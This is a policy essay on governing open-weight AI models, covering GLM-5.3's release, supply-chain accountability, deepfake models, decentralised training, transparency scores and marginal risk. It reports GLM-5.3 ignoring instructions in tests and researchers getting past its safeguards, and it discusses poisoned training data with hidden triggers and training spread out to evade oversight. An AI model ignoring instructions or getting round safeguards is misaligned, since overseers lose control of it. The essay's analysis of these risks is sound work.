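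Independent results came too late to affect the decision to release GLM-5.3's weights. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its assessment on 17 September, almost three weeks after the release. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. In October the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed some complex simulated attacks and, in separate tests, had repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

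Z.ai had also planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. It could enforce that restriction on its own service, but Axios reported that the company admitted it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

The delay probably helped, because the security partners had time to find and repair flaws before attackers could use the same model privately. But two weeks is short compared with the several months' head start that Anthropic had given selected defenders with Claude Mythos Preview, which it kept closed.

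Holding a model back for longer also delays its benefits. Hugging Face used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models after safeguards had prevented leading American models from helping. A longer delay would have been easier to justify if Z.ai had said in advance which test results would lead it to release or withhold the model.

### Whether testing rules would favour rich companies

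Critics of mandatory testing suspect regulatory capture, which happens when an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. David Sacks, an investor and President Trump's former AI adviser, accuses Amodei of using fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. Sacks expects such rules to eliminate competition from start-ups and open models. He also predicts that models would wait in long queues for approval, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

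Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or training costs, or apply only to the most advanced models. Kahn adds that regulation need not destroy competition. Large chains probably find it easier to comply with San Francisco's food safety rules, but the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is limited, because a restaurant does not need an inspector's approval for each new dish.

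The exemptions largely address Sacks's point about small developers. They do not help Z.ai, Moonshot or Meta, whose most capable open models compete directly with closed ones. For these companies, the standard for passing may matter more than the cost of the test. If testers take account of monitoring and the power to close accounts, a closed model could pass while an open model equally good at designing cyberattacks fails. That difference may be justified because the risks are different, but it would also help Anthropic's business.

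How long models would queue for testing depends on how many need it and how many qualified testers there are. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, about three weeks after Z.ai published the weights. Developers could tolerate a delay of that length for a major release, but a new review for every small update would be a heavy burden.

### Developers in other countries

Sacks also argues that testing would handicap American companies because China would not adopt the same rules. Amodei accepts that testing would work only if it were global and included even the Chinese government. He thinks limited cooperation is possible on biological weapons, because China has its own reasons to fear them.

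MacCarthy would require both foreign and domestic models to pass the safety review before entering the US market. He thinks this would give the United States more leverage in talks with China due to begin in September. The threat of exclusion would put pressure on a company that sells subscriptions to Americans, but less on a developer that gives its model weights away and earns its money elsewhere.

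Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 is some evidence that Chinese developers will delay a release even if no American law requires it, but the company chose its own tests and deadline. An international agreement would need to settle at least which abilities to test for and who may see the results. Governments might also be reluctant to let foreigners examine their best models before release.

### Abilities that appear after the test

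A test measures a model as it is at the time, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further. GLM-5.3, for example, uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights Z.ai published on 16 June. After two more months and a great deal of extra training, the score on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Even an accurate test of GLM-5.2 in June would not have measured that later ability.

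Few organisations could repeat what Z.ai did, because it had the computing power, the expertise and a large collection of simulated workspaces to train the model in. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai used AI agents to build many of those workspaces, so this kind of training may become easier to copy.

Testers can partly allow for later changes by training the model on dangerous tasks themselves before release and judging the result. They would still have to guess how much money and skill someone else might invest a year later. Özcan and colleagues point out that even ordinary, well-meaning fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards without standard tests detecting it.

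The other remedy is to test again whenever someone changes a model substantially. Hugging Face lists three fine-tuned and 37 compressed versions of GLM-5.3 alone. A rule that applies only to the original developer would not require anyone to test them.

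## The case for governing the whole supply chain as well as the largest developers

Some researchers see the lack of testing for modified models as part of a wider weakness in AI governance. They agree that the largest developers need oversight, but think it should also cover the organisations that adapt, host and deploy models.

### How the argument works

A model's behaviour in use depends partly on choices people make after base training. Suppose a clinic offers its patients a chatbot built on an open-weight model. A volunteer fine-tuned the model on medical conversations, another compressed it, an inference host runs it, and a software company wrote the instructions that guide its answers. Tests of the base model would not show whether the fine-tuning weakened the model's safeguards, the compression made it less accurate, or the instructions fail to mention emergencies.

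The maker of a closed model could see much of this work, but the maker of an open-weight model may not know that the volunteers, the software company or the clinic exist.

Yet the best-known voluntary pledges come from base developers. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their most capable models. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI. The volunteers in the clinic example have made no such commitment, and probably nobody has asked them to make one.

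Academic research has a similar slant. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* notes that much of the scholarship focuses on a few companies. Even studies of the AI value chain mostly examine how companies build models and pay less attention to how other industries use them.

Supporters of wider governance conclude that nobody is responsible for some risks, or for some useful safety work, such as testing a model again after fine-tuning or warning its users if the base model turns out to have a flaw. Ordinary laws on negligence or fraud still apply to the clinic and its suppliers, but they mostly take effect after the harm is done, and nobody has the job of looking for the problem beforehand.

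### Why each organisation sees only part of the chain

In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which an organisation can no longer see who is involved. A company usually knows its own suppliers and customers, but often not its suppliers' suppliers or its customers' customers, so it cannot easily judge the risks those parties create or hold them to account.

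In the clinic example, the clinic knows the software company but may never have heard of the volunteer who compressed the model. The base developer doesn't know that the clinic uses its model, so it cannot warn the clinic about a flaw. Developers of closed models also have limited knowledge of their users. A company that sells access to its model through an API knows which businesses pay for it, but not necessarily who uses those businesses' products. A developer that publishes its model's weights knows much less about its users, because it may not even know who downloads them.

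For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, universities and open-source projects about guidelines for responsible AI. Such guidelines ask engineers to consider how their system might cause harm, which assumes that they control the system and know its purpose. Many of the engineers worked on one component of a larger product, and they often felt that these questions were not theirs to answer or that they had no power to act on the answers.

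Interviews with 27 people cannot show how common this attitude is, but they explain how neglect can arise without bad intentions. Someone who makes a general-purpose component doesn't know how others will use it, and a user may not be able to inspect it, so each can reasonably expect the other to check for harm.

### Who makes and adapts open models

The case for wider governance would be weak if a few companies made nearly all the open models that people use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* tests whether they do, using Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Four of its authors work at Hugging Face, which benefits if its site seems important, but the company also has the best available data.

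The study covers 851,000 models, which account for 97.6% of all downloads from the site. It leaves out models with fewer than 200 downloads. To avoid counting automated traffic, it counts only one download per user per day. For many of its results, it also ignores downloads of models more than a year old, because old software often fetches these automatically without anyone using them.

Human annotators examined the 2,875 models that had been among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week. Companies' share of downloads in this group fell by almost half.

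| Who published the model | Share of downloads, 2022 and earlier | Share of downloads, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | 69.2% | 37.0% |
| Unaffiliated users | 16.5% | 38.7% |
| Online communities | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Non-profit organisations | 4.7% | 5.4% |

Google, Meta and OpenAI once had 40–60% of downloads between them, but by 2025 their share was marginal. Repackaging of their models by other people explains only part of the decline. Developers outside the top 20 increased their share from about 20% to more than 50% even when the study credited each download to the developer of the base model.

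Derivative models received about two-fifths of downloads in the closely examined group: 21% went to fine-tuned models, 16% to models made by continuing a base model's original training, and 4% to compressed models. At least 7% of downloads were of models that people had adapted more than once, so the person who made the latest change may have known little about the earlier ones. The true share of derivatives may be higher, because the sample excludes the many variants that only a few hundred people download.

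The study also identifies a group of intermediaries that mostly repackage other developers' models to run more efficiently. Three of them, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, received over 22% of downloads of models created in the last year of the data. Lmstudio-community alone had 16.4%, more than DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen combined. Rules that covered only the developers of base models would miss some of the most popular distributors.

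It is also hard to say which government could regulate many of these publishers. More than half of the downloads in that last year went to models from individuals or from organisations that operate mainly online or have no single national base. The study did not record which countries the individuals live in, to protect their privacy.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of influence. A hospital might download a model once and use it for thousands of patients, while a hobbyist might never open the file. The median downloaded model in 2025 was also small, with 406 million weights. Kimi K3 is almost 7,000 times as large. The figures are good evidence about who shapes the open models that most people download, but weak evidence about the most powerful ones.

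### Why a map of business ties looks more concentrated

A second study, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), gives a very different picture. It examines the relationships between organisations, such as who invests in whom and who supplies models, data or chips to whom.

The researchers started with 36 large model providers. For each one, a program searched Google month by month from November 2022 for news of partnerships, investments and other deals. A language model then extracted the relationships from the pages. By October 2026 they had over 13,000 documents and about 9,700 actors, mostly companies. They checked 50 relationships by hand and confirmed every detail of 45. They could no longer check the sources for four others, and the remaining one was wrong about whether a deal was already in place.

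The best-connected tenth of companies have 80% of the recorded ties. The companies with the most ties include Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Cen and colleagues also calculated how many equally connected companies would produce the same concentration. If that number is far below the actual number of companies, a few companies have most of the ties.

| Part of the network | Companies | Equally connected companies that would give the same concentration |
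| --- | --- | --- |
| All ties | 3,677 | 51 |
| Chips and computing | 740 | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 38 |

To find chokepoints, the researchers sorted the network into groups of organisations that share many partners, then counted each organisation's partners outside its own group. Google had 574 such partners, OpenAI 496 and Microsoft 459. In chips and computing, Nvidia had 165, more than three times as many as AMD, which came second. If one of these companies failed or cut off its customers, the effects could spread through several parts of the industry at once.

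The results partly reflect how the researchers searched. Every search included the name of one of the 36 providers, which helps explain why those providers appear at the centre. Volunteers who publish fine-tuned models rarely issue press releases, so the searches were likely to miss them. For their main analysis, the researchers dropped any actor that appeared fewer than three times, which removed over half of the names. They acknowledge that the map is most complete around large model providers.

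Cen and colleagues counted business ties rather than sales or users, so their figures do not measure market power directly. The figures are still good evidence that a few companies supply much of what everyone else depends on. The map contains much less information about the people who adapt models, but this gap is not evidence that they are unimportant.

The two studies are compatible because a few companies can control the chips, cloud computing and leading models while many thousands of people decide how smaller open models behave. Cen and colleagues similarly describe control as concentrated at the top of the supply chain while use and risk grow quickly at the bottom.

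### Sexual deepfakes as a downstream harm

Sexual deepfakes show how a serious harm can arise after a base developer has finished its work. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, identified almost 35,000 downloadable models that people had adapted to produce images of identifiable individuals. The models were on Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, with most on Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022.

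About 96% of the models depicted women. The people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many of the descriptions indicated that the model was for making sexual images without the person's consent, though the study did not show this for all 35,000.

Making one of these models takes little skill or money. The maker starts with an open-weight image model, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, and collects as few as 20 photographs of the target. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights on the photographs. This can take 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. The resulting file is small and easy to share, and anyone who has the base model can use it.

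Testing Stable Diffusion before its release could have shown that the model was easy to adapt, but not which women people would later target. The developer could have made abuse harder, for example by removing sexual images from the training data. But a model can depict a particular woman only after someone trains it on her photographs. The person who trains the adapted model, the site that hosts it and any service that runs it are best placed to prevent this abuse.

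The hosting sites already prohibited such models, so the failure came from weak enforcement as well as missing rules. In May 2025 Civitai went further and banned all models of real people. Users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (2025). A ban by one host is much less effective if other hosts still accept the models.

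Hosts have even less influence over people who run models entirely on their own machines. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet. The charity has found that offenders prefer open models for making such images because they can run them offline, where almost nobody can detect or block the content. Governing the whole supply chain would do little about offenders who already have the model files, but it could make the files harder to get.

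### How training across many sites could weaken oversight

Base training may also become harder to supervise. Many proposals for monitoring powerful AI rely on the size of the data centres that train it. The largest training runs draw well over 100 megawatts of electricity, about as much as 80,000 households, and few companies can build a site that large. A government can therefore find the sites, ask their owners what they are doing and, if necessary, order them to stop.

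Developers have traditionally kept training chips in one place because the chips must constantly exchange information. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model on a different part of the data, and the sites combine their changes only occasionally. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that such methods often reduce communication by as much as 500 times. During the training of INTELLECT-1, computers on different continents combined their work only once every 38 minutes, over ordinary internet connections.

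Kryś and colleagues distinguish two uses of these methods. In distributed training, one company coordinates several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, so a regulator can still hold that company responsible. In decentralised training, many people contribute computers over the internet, with no central organisation coordinating them. No project had fully achieved this by 2025, but several start-ups were working towards it.

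Both could make oversight harder. A run spread across many small sites is less conspicuous than one in a huge data centre. A developer could divide a run among several cloud companies so that none notices a job large enough to report. The companies might detect this by comparing their records, but at present they have little reason to share them. A fully decentralised network would have no single operator to shut down, and new computers could replace any that a government disconnected.

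The same problem could affect finished models. A government can currently pressure the companies that host the largest open-weight models, but it would lose that option if thousands of people could run such a model together over the internet.

These methods have advanced quickly. The start-ups that Kryś and colleagues described had trained models with about 10 billion weights. In March 2026, *Covenant-72B* (2026) presented a model with 72 billion weights, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Anyone could contribute a computer without approval, and participants could join and leave during training. The model performed about as well as models of similar scale trained in the usual way.

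That is impressive, but far behind the leading developers. By the usual estimate, training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, slightly less than Meta used for the largest LLaMA model three years earlier. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead, because they have far more chips and can adopt any useful method that smaller groups invent. By contrast, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to detect the largest training runs within a decade.

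For now, further training of published models is probably the more pressing concern. Kryś and colleagues consider it particularly well suited to scattered computers, so a skilled group without a large data centre might eventually achieve something like Z.ai's improvement of GLM-5.2.

### The objection that a few companies pose the gravest dangers

The main objection is that governments should concentrate on the leading developers because the worst dangers come from the most capable models. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, makes this argument. The post discloses that its author works for a company that serves open-weight models and so has an interest in directing regulation elsewhere.

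The danger that most worries danielms is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more powerful successors until one is too powerful for anyone to contain. Current open-weight models are not intelligent enough to start this process and cannot work independently for long enough. Smaller laboratories also lack the enormous computing power that AI research requires. The leading companies' unreleased models are far better at that research, and danielms thinks their lead is probably growing.

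If that is right, the danger would arise inside a few companies before they released anything, so duties for model hubs, inference hosts and people who fine-tune models would come too late. The remedy danielms proposes is a law to stop the development of more advanced models, since the companies will not restrain themselves. Banning open-weight models is unnecessary for this purpose and might be counterproductive.

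Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* adds that the leading closed models have usually been about six months ahead of the best open ones. If the large companies learned to make their models safe but open models remained dangerous, the closed models could use those six months to warn people about the danger and help them prepare. The essay does not assume the companies will succeed, and says nobody currently knows how to align AI.

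Concentrating on a few companies is also practical, because a regulator could examine a dozen developers closely but not hundreds of thousands of people who publish models. Correcting a fault in a base model before its release protects everyone who later builds on it, including people who would never read a regulator's guidance.

### Which risks the objection covers

The objection is persuasive about dangers that only the most capable models can create, but much less so about harms that require only an ordinary model.

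| Risk | Would oversight of the leading developers address it? |
| --- | --- |
| AI systems improve themselves beyond human control | Mostly, because few companies have the models and computing power |
| A new ability helps people attack computers or make biological weapons | At first, but open models may acquire the ability later |
| Fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards | Only partly, because the change happens after release |
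| People make sexual deepfakes | Hardly, because small and old models are good enough |
| A business deploys a model badly | Hardly, because the fault lies in how the business uses it |

For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the objection depends on how people use the time before open models catch up with closed ones. A dangerous ability may appear in closed models six months before it appears in open ones, but software companies still have to fix their products and inference hosts have to prepare for misuse. A warning from Anthropic or OpenAI does not make anyone responsible for that work. Companies and hosts would also have less time if open models caught up faster.

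danielms argues only that open-weight models are not the most immediate danger, and does not claim to address deepfakes or badly designed chatbots. Someone could accept the whole post and still want Civitai or a clinic's software supplier to have duties. The two kinds of oversight would compete for political attention, but they need not rely on the same officials, because inspectors at a leading laboratory need different skills from the police and consumer regulators who deal with deepfakes and faulty products.

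Supporters of wider governance also have a good reply to the practical objection. Regulators would not need to supervise every volunteer, because a few organisations handle much of the traffic in open models. Hugging Face hosts most of the well-known models, Civitai hosted most of the deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues found, and three repackagers accounted for more than a fifth of recent downloads. A regulator could deal with organisations like these almost as easily as with the leading developers.

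## What openness makes visible and what it leaves hidden

Any regulator needs information about models and what people do with them. Supporters of open release often count transparency among its benefits. They are partly right, but "transparency" can mean at least four things: access to the model, knowledge of how its developer made it, knowledge of how people use it, and knowledge of how the developer makes decisions.

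### Four kinds of transparency

The table compares what outsiders can learn about each type of model.

| Kind of transparency | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model itself | Its answers, and sometimes a few probabilities | The weights and everything the model calculates | The same, often with copies saved during training |
| How the developer made it | What the developer discloses | The model's structure, and what the developer discloses | The training data and code |
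| How people use it | What the developer reports from its own records | Very little, because nobody has complete records | Very little, for the same reason |
| How the developer makes decisions | What the developer discloses | What the developer discloses | What the developer discloses, though the code and data record its technical choices |

Users of a closed model see its answers but not the calculations behind them. They also have to trust that they are getting the model they pay for. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed developer could serve a different model from the one it advertises, or change the model later. People who run downloaded weights on their own machines know that the model stays the same.

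Outsiders can learn a model's size and structure from its weights, but little about how the developer made it. They cannot, for example, get a list of the training documents from the weights. They need the data and code that come with a fully open model, such as OLMo from the American research institute Ai2, to learn these things.

Publishing more about a model does not show how people use it. Published files also do not show why a company thought the model was safe to release, or who could have stopped the release.

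### Research that needs the weights

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) examines which scientific conclusions researchers can safely draw from each type of model, and concludes that closed models are unsuitable for most research into how language models behave and why. One author works at EleutherAI, which publishes fully open models.

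Open weights make it easier to replicate experiments on a model. Researchers tested how well the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could tell whether a number was prime, and found that performance differed by up to 60% between versions. OpenAI has since retired both versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat that part of the experiment. With an open-weight model, another team could run the same weights years later, provided someone had kept a copy. Its results might still differ slightly, because hardware and software settings also affect a model's output.

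Weights also let researchers see the probabilities of answers a model didn't give. Before producing each token, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. In an example from Michaelov and colleagues, a camper forgets her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. "Leaves" would be an unusual but possible ending, while "water" would make no sense. A researcher with the weights can check whether the model gives "leaves" the higher probability. Through a chat window, the researcher would see only the ending the model produced, which might be neither. Asking the model which ending is more plausible would be a different test, because it also measures how well the model answers questions.

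Interpretability research goes further and studies the calculations inside a model that lead to its answers. This requires access to the model's internal states, the numbers it computes between receiving a text and replying. For example, safeguards are often easier to get past in languages that are rare in the training data. Zingg and colleagues cite research showing that models use largely the same internal mechanism to refuse requests in different languages, but are worse at separating harmful requests from harmless ones outside English. Anyone with a chat window could discover that safeguards fail more often in some languages, but finding out where in the process they fail requires access to the model's internals.

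A closed product also combines the language model with other software, such as hidden instructions, filters and web search. If the product does well at arithmetic, a built-in calculator might be the reason. A researcher with the weights can test the language model alone.

Closed developers could offer some of this access without publishing weights. They could keep old versions available and report the probability a model assigns to any answer a researcher chooses, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that currently offers either guaranteed long-term access to old versions or the probabilities of chosen answers.

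Some research does not need open weights. If a closed model produces a mathematical proof, anyone can check the proof, and it stays valid after the developer retires the model. Researchers who study how chatbots affect people should usually test the products people use, many of which are closed.

### What the Transparency Index found

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. A company gets one point for each indicator if it discloses a particular piece of information, usually about its flagship model. Of these indicators, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources behind the model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and the policies that govern it. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, which hosts open models and therefore benefits from their popularity.

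The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest result since the index began in 2023, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

| Flagship model | Scores | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-weight | IBM 95, AI21 Labs 66, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 | 50 |
| Closed | Writer 72, Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 | 35 |

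IBM's high score accounts for much of the 15-point gap between open-weight and closed developers. Without IBM, the open-weight developers average 39. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are among the most influential, average 30, which is below the closed developers' average.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta can publish their weights and still score poorly because doing so directly earns only one point. Most of the other points depend on written disclosures. DeepSeek and Alibaba earned no points for information about usage, impact or monitoring after release, and Alibaba also earned none for information about its model's risks. Meta did not publish a technical report for its flagship, Llama 4.

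The scoring method probably lowered some of these results. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, from public documents. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they used the reports to disclose new information. The method can't explain Meta's score, because Meta wrote its own report.

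A company's customers may affect how much it discloses more than whether it publishes weights. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, and Writer's flagship model is closed. A bank that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask how the developer made the model. IBM advertises its openness about how it makes its models.

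The fall in the average score since 2024 is smaller than it looks. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers adapted the rest from old ones. Some became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point with an incomplete description of its model's capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have. The 2025 index also added four companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged under 22 points. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell by only five or six points.

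Part of the decline in transparency scores is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024, but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. But Mistral's score dropped from 55 to 18 probably in part because the researchers assessed an open-weight model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025.

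### Why developers withhold training data

The companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size, languages and subjects, earning only 15% of the available points on average. Open-weight developers did slightly better than most closed ones because Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta revealed how much data they had used. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that IBM was the only company to describe its data in enough detail for outside researchers to replicate it and to give outsiders, such as auditors, access to it.

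Copyright is the most obvious reason developers keep training data secret. Anthropic settled one lawsuit, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. A developer that publishes its data lets every author and publisher search it for their own work, and Zingg and colleagues think this risk has already led developers to release less. Training data can also contain personal information, or material licensed for training but not for publication.

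Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Google told the index researchers that disclosing its computing power, together with details of its model and data, could help competitors work out its methods. It also warned that someone who knows where a developer collects text could plant harmful material there, an attack known as data poisoning. Anthropic repeated a single sentence about competitive advantage and intellectual property as its explanation for 27 indicators.

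Privacy and licensing are good reasons not to publish the documents, but they don't stop a company from describing what kinds of documents it used. Fear of copyright claims is understandable, but it is a poor reason for public policy to allow secrecy, because the developers who may have infringed the most would benefit the most. As for trade secrets, IBM's near-perfect score shows that a company can disclose far more than its competitors do. However, IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, a small fraction of what a leading model costs, so it had less to lose by disclosing.

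Disclosure can also get worse from one model to the next. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored 41 releases from 17 model families on 24 of the index's indicators, all concerning a model's initial training. In 24 comparisons between successive releases in the same family, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. DeepSeek scored 6 for each of its first three releases, then 5, 4 and 3, the last for a version of DeepSeek-V4. A lower score may mean only that a developer kept the same methods without saying so, because the study counted earlier documents only if the developer stated that they still applied.

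### The charge of openwashing

Critics accuse some developers of "openwashing", a word modelled on "greenwashing". *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes it as using talk of openness for reputational or legal benefit without releasing what would make a model fully open source. Developers can benefit legally because the EU's AI Act reduces some obligations for models under an open-source licence.

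Meta is the best-known company accused of openwashing. The Open Source Initiative made the accusation because Meta described its Llama models as open source although their licences restricted who could use them and for what purposes. The accusation was fair, because "open source" has an established meaning that the Llama licences did not meet.

It would be unfair to a developer that calls its model "open-weight" and says plainly what it has withheld. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 is also a borderline case. Zingg and colleagues class it as fully transparent, although Nvidia left out some training data that it had no right to redistribute. A list of what the developer has released and withheld is more useful than either label.

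### The argument for fully open models

James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, thinks the July 2026 letter on open weights stopped short of the real goal. In *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (Stanford HAI, 2026), he says open weights are progress but calls them "open distribution" because people still can't see what the developer trained the model on or why it behaves as it does.

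Landay wants models to meet "Open Science", the highest standard of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework. The developer must release the code, the tools and the training data, or at least a thorough account of the data that outsiders can audit. Outside researchers must also have a practical way to study, modify and contribute to the model.

Landay's strongest argument is that some research requires more than a model's weights. A researcher studying how training data shaped a model's cultural assumptions can find those assumptions with the weights alone, but has to guess at their cause. If the data and code were also available, the researcher could look for the relevant documents, remove them, retrain a small model and see what changes. He adds that major advances such as the transformer, the design behind most language models, came from published research that other scientists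 could examine and build on.

Access to training data also helps people interpret test results. A model may do well on a test because its training data included the questions. None of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their tests, but anyone can search a fully open model's training data for test questions.

Fully open models come with much more information than open-weight models. In Islam and Zaman's audit, 14 fully open or similarly reproducible releases averaged 16.1 points out of 24, while 27 open-weight releases averaged 5.2. Part of this difference comes from the method, since Islam and Zaman used the availability of data and code both to sort the models and to score them. Even among the 14 more open releases, none adequately reported how much of its data was in each language, although researchers could work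 much of this out from the data.

Landay also says that open source, unlike open weights, lets people decide whether they can trust a model. This claim is weaker, because outsiders usually cannot confirm that the published data and code produced the published weights. With open-source software, they can often rebuild the program from its code and check that the result matches the original exactly. Retraining a large model would be extremely expensive, and random variation would almost certainly produce different weights even with the same data and code.

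A dishonest developer could therefore publish clean data but train on something else. It could also hide a few harmful documents among billions of harmless ones, which might be enough to make the model misbehave when it encounters a particular phrase. Zingg and colleagues conclude that users of a fully open model still have to trust its developer to a significant degree. If the developer used another company's model to generate some of the training data, as many do, users also have to trust that company to some extent.

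This weakens the case for fully open models but does not defeat it. Outsiders can still inspect the code, search the data and repeat parts of the training to see whether they get similar results, so a dishonest developer has more to conceal. Technical solutions may also emerge. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a small model for which anyone can verify every operation on every piece of training data. Developers could also train a model inside secure chips that sign a record of the data, code and resulting weights, but users would then have to trust the chip manufacturer instead of the developer. So far, researchers have demonstrated these methods only on small models or for fine-tuning.

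The greater obstacle is money. Landay, whose own university, Stanford, would benefit, wants universities to build leading models because they can pursue long-term research with no obvious commercial value. A university would also need far more computing power than most now have, and if it published all its data, it could not use valuable material whose owners forbid publication. For now, fully open models are more useful for understanding how training works than for studying the most capable systems.

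### Who can see how people use a model

A closed provider can monitor how people use its model and report what it finds to the public or the police. Anthropic, for instance, has published findings from one million conversations with its Claude models, including the kinds of work people use the models for.

A provider that can monitor its users does not necessarily share what it learns, so outsiders still have to trust its account. The provider decides which incidents to report and when. Meta, for example, revealed the Muse Spark 1.1 break-in almost four weeks after it began selling the model. The companies in the Transparency Index earned only 25% of the available points for usage data, and none gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. Midjourney and xAI, which both run closed models, earned no points for disclosing how they monitor their models after release.

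There are no complete usage records for downloaded models, only download counts and whatever inference hosts log. IBM's high score for usage data does not mean that it knows how people use its models, because companies get credit on the index for admitting that they lack information and naming whoever has it. IBM disclosed that it lacks information from the businesses that deploy its models.

Misuse of open and closed models is hard to compare fairly. If OpenAI reports banning 100 accounts for attempted fraud, the public learns of 100 cases, but there might be no report if the same people had used a downloaded model. A lack of recorded misuse is therefore weak evidence that an open-weight model is safe. Similarly, a closed provider that looks hard for abuse may seem to have a worse problem than one that does not look.

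Independent auditors could check a closed provider's claims by inspecting its records under a confidentiality agreement. For downloaded models, they would have to piece together evidence from hosts, victims and police investigations. Requiring everyone who runs these models to log their use would provide the missing records, but it would also take away the privacy that leads hospitals and law firms to run models themselves.

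### What outsiders know about developers' decisions

People outside a company may also want to know how it decides that a model is ready for release. Seven of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index had disclosed risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which they would add safeguards or withhold a model. Alibaba and DeepSeek were among the six that had not. Only four companies tested their flagship model for risks before release and published the results when they released it: IBM and AI21 Labs, which publish weights, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which kept their flagships' weights private.

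Closed developers can disclose more about their decisions than open-weight developers do. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned 60% of the points for information about risks, while DeepSeek and Meta each earned 20%. California and the European Union now require some developers to disclose more about how they manage risk.

Published weights only partly make up for missing safety information. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, from the Centre for Future Generations, notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar capability within weeks of OpenAI's 2025 release of gpt-oss, but did not present comparable evaluations. The two companies may have judged their models safe, but outsiders had to trust that judgment. Independent researchers could test the weights only after release, too late to influence the decision to publish them.

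## How much risk open release adds

Missing safety evidence matters most when publishing a model makes serious harm more likely. A model that can help with cyberattacks adds little danger if attackers already have equally good tools, and much more if they don't. Since 2024, governments and research groups have measured part of this added danger, mostly for hacking.

### What marginal risk means

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to assess marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). It has six steps:

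1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Identify the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
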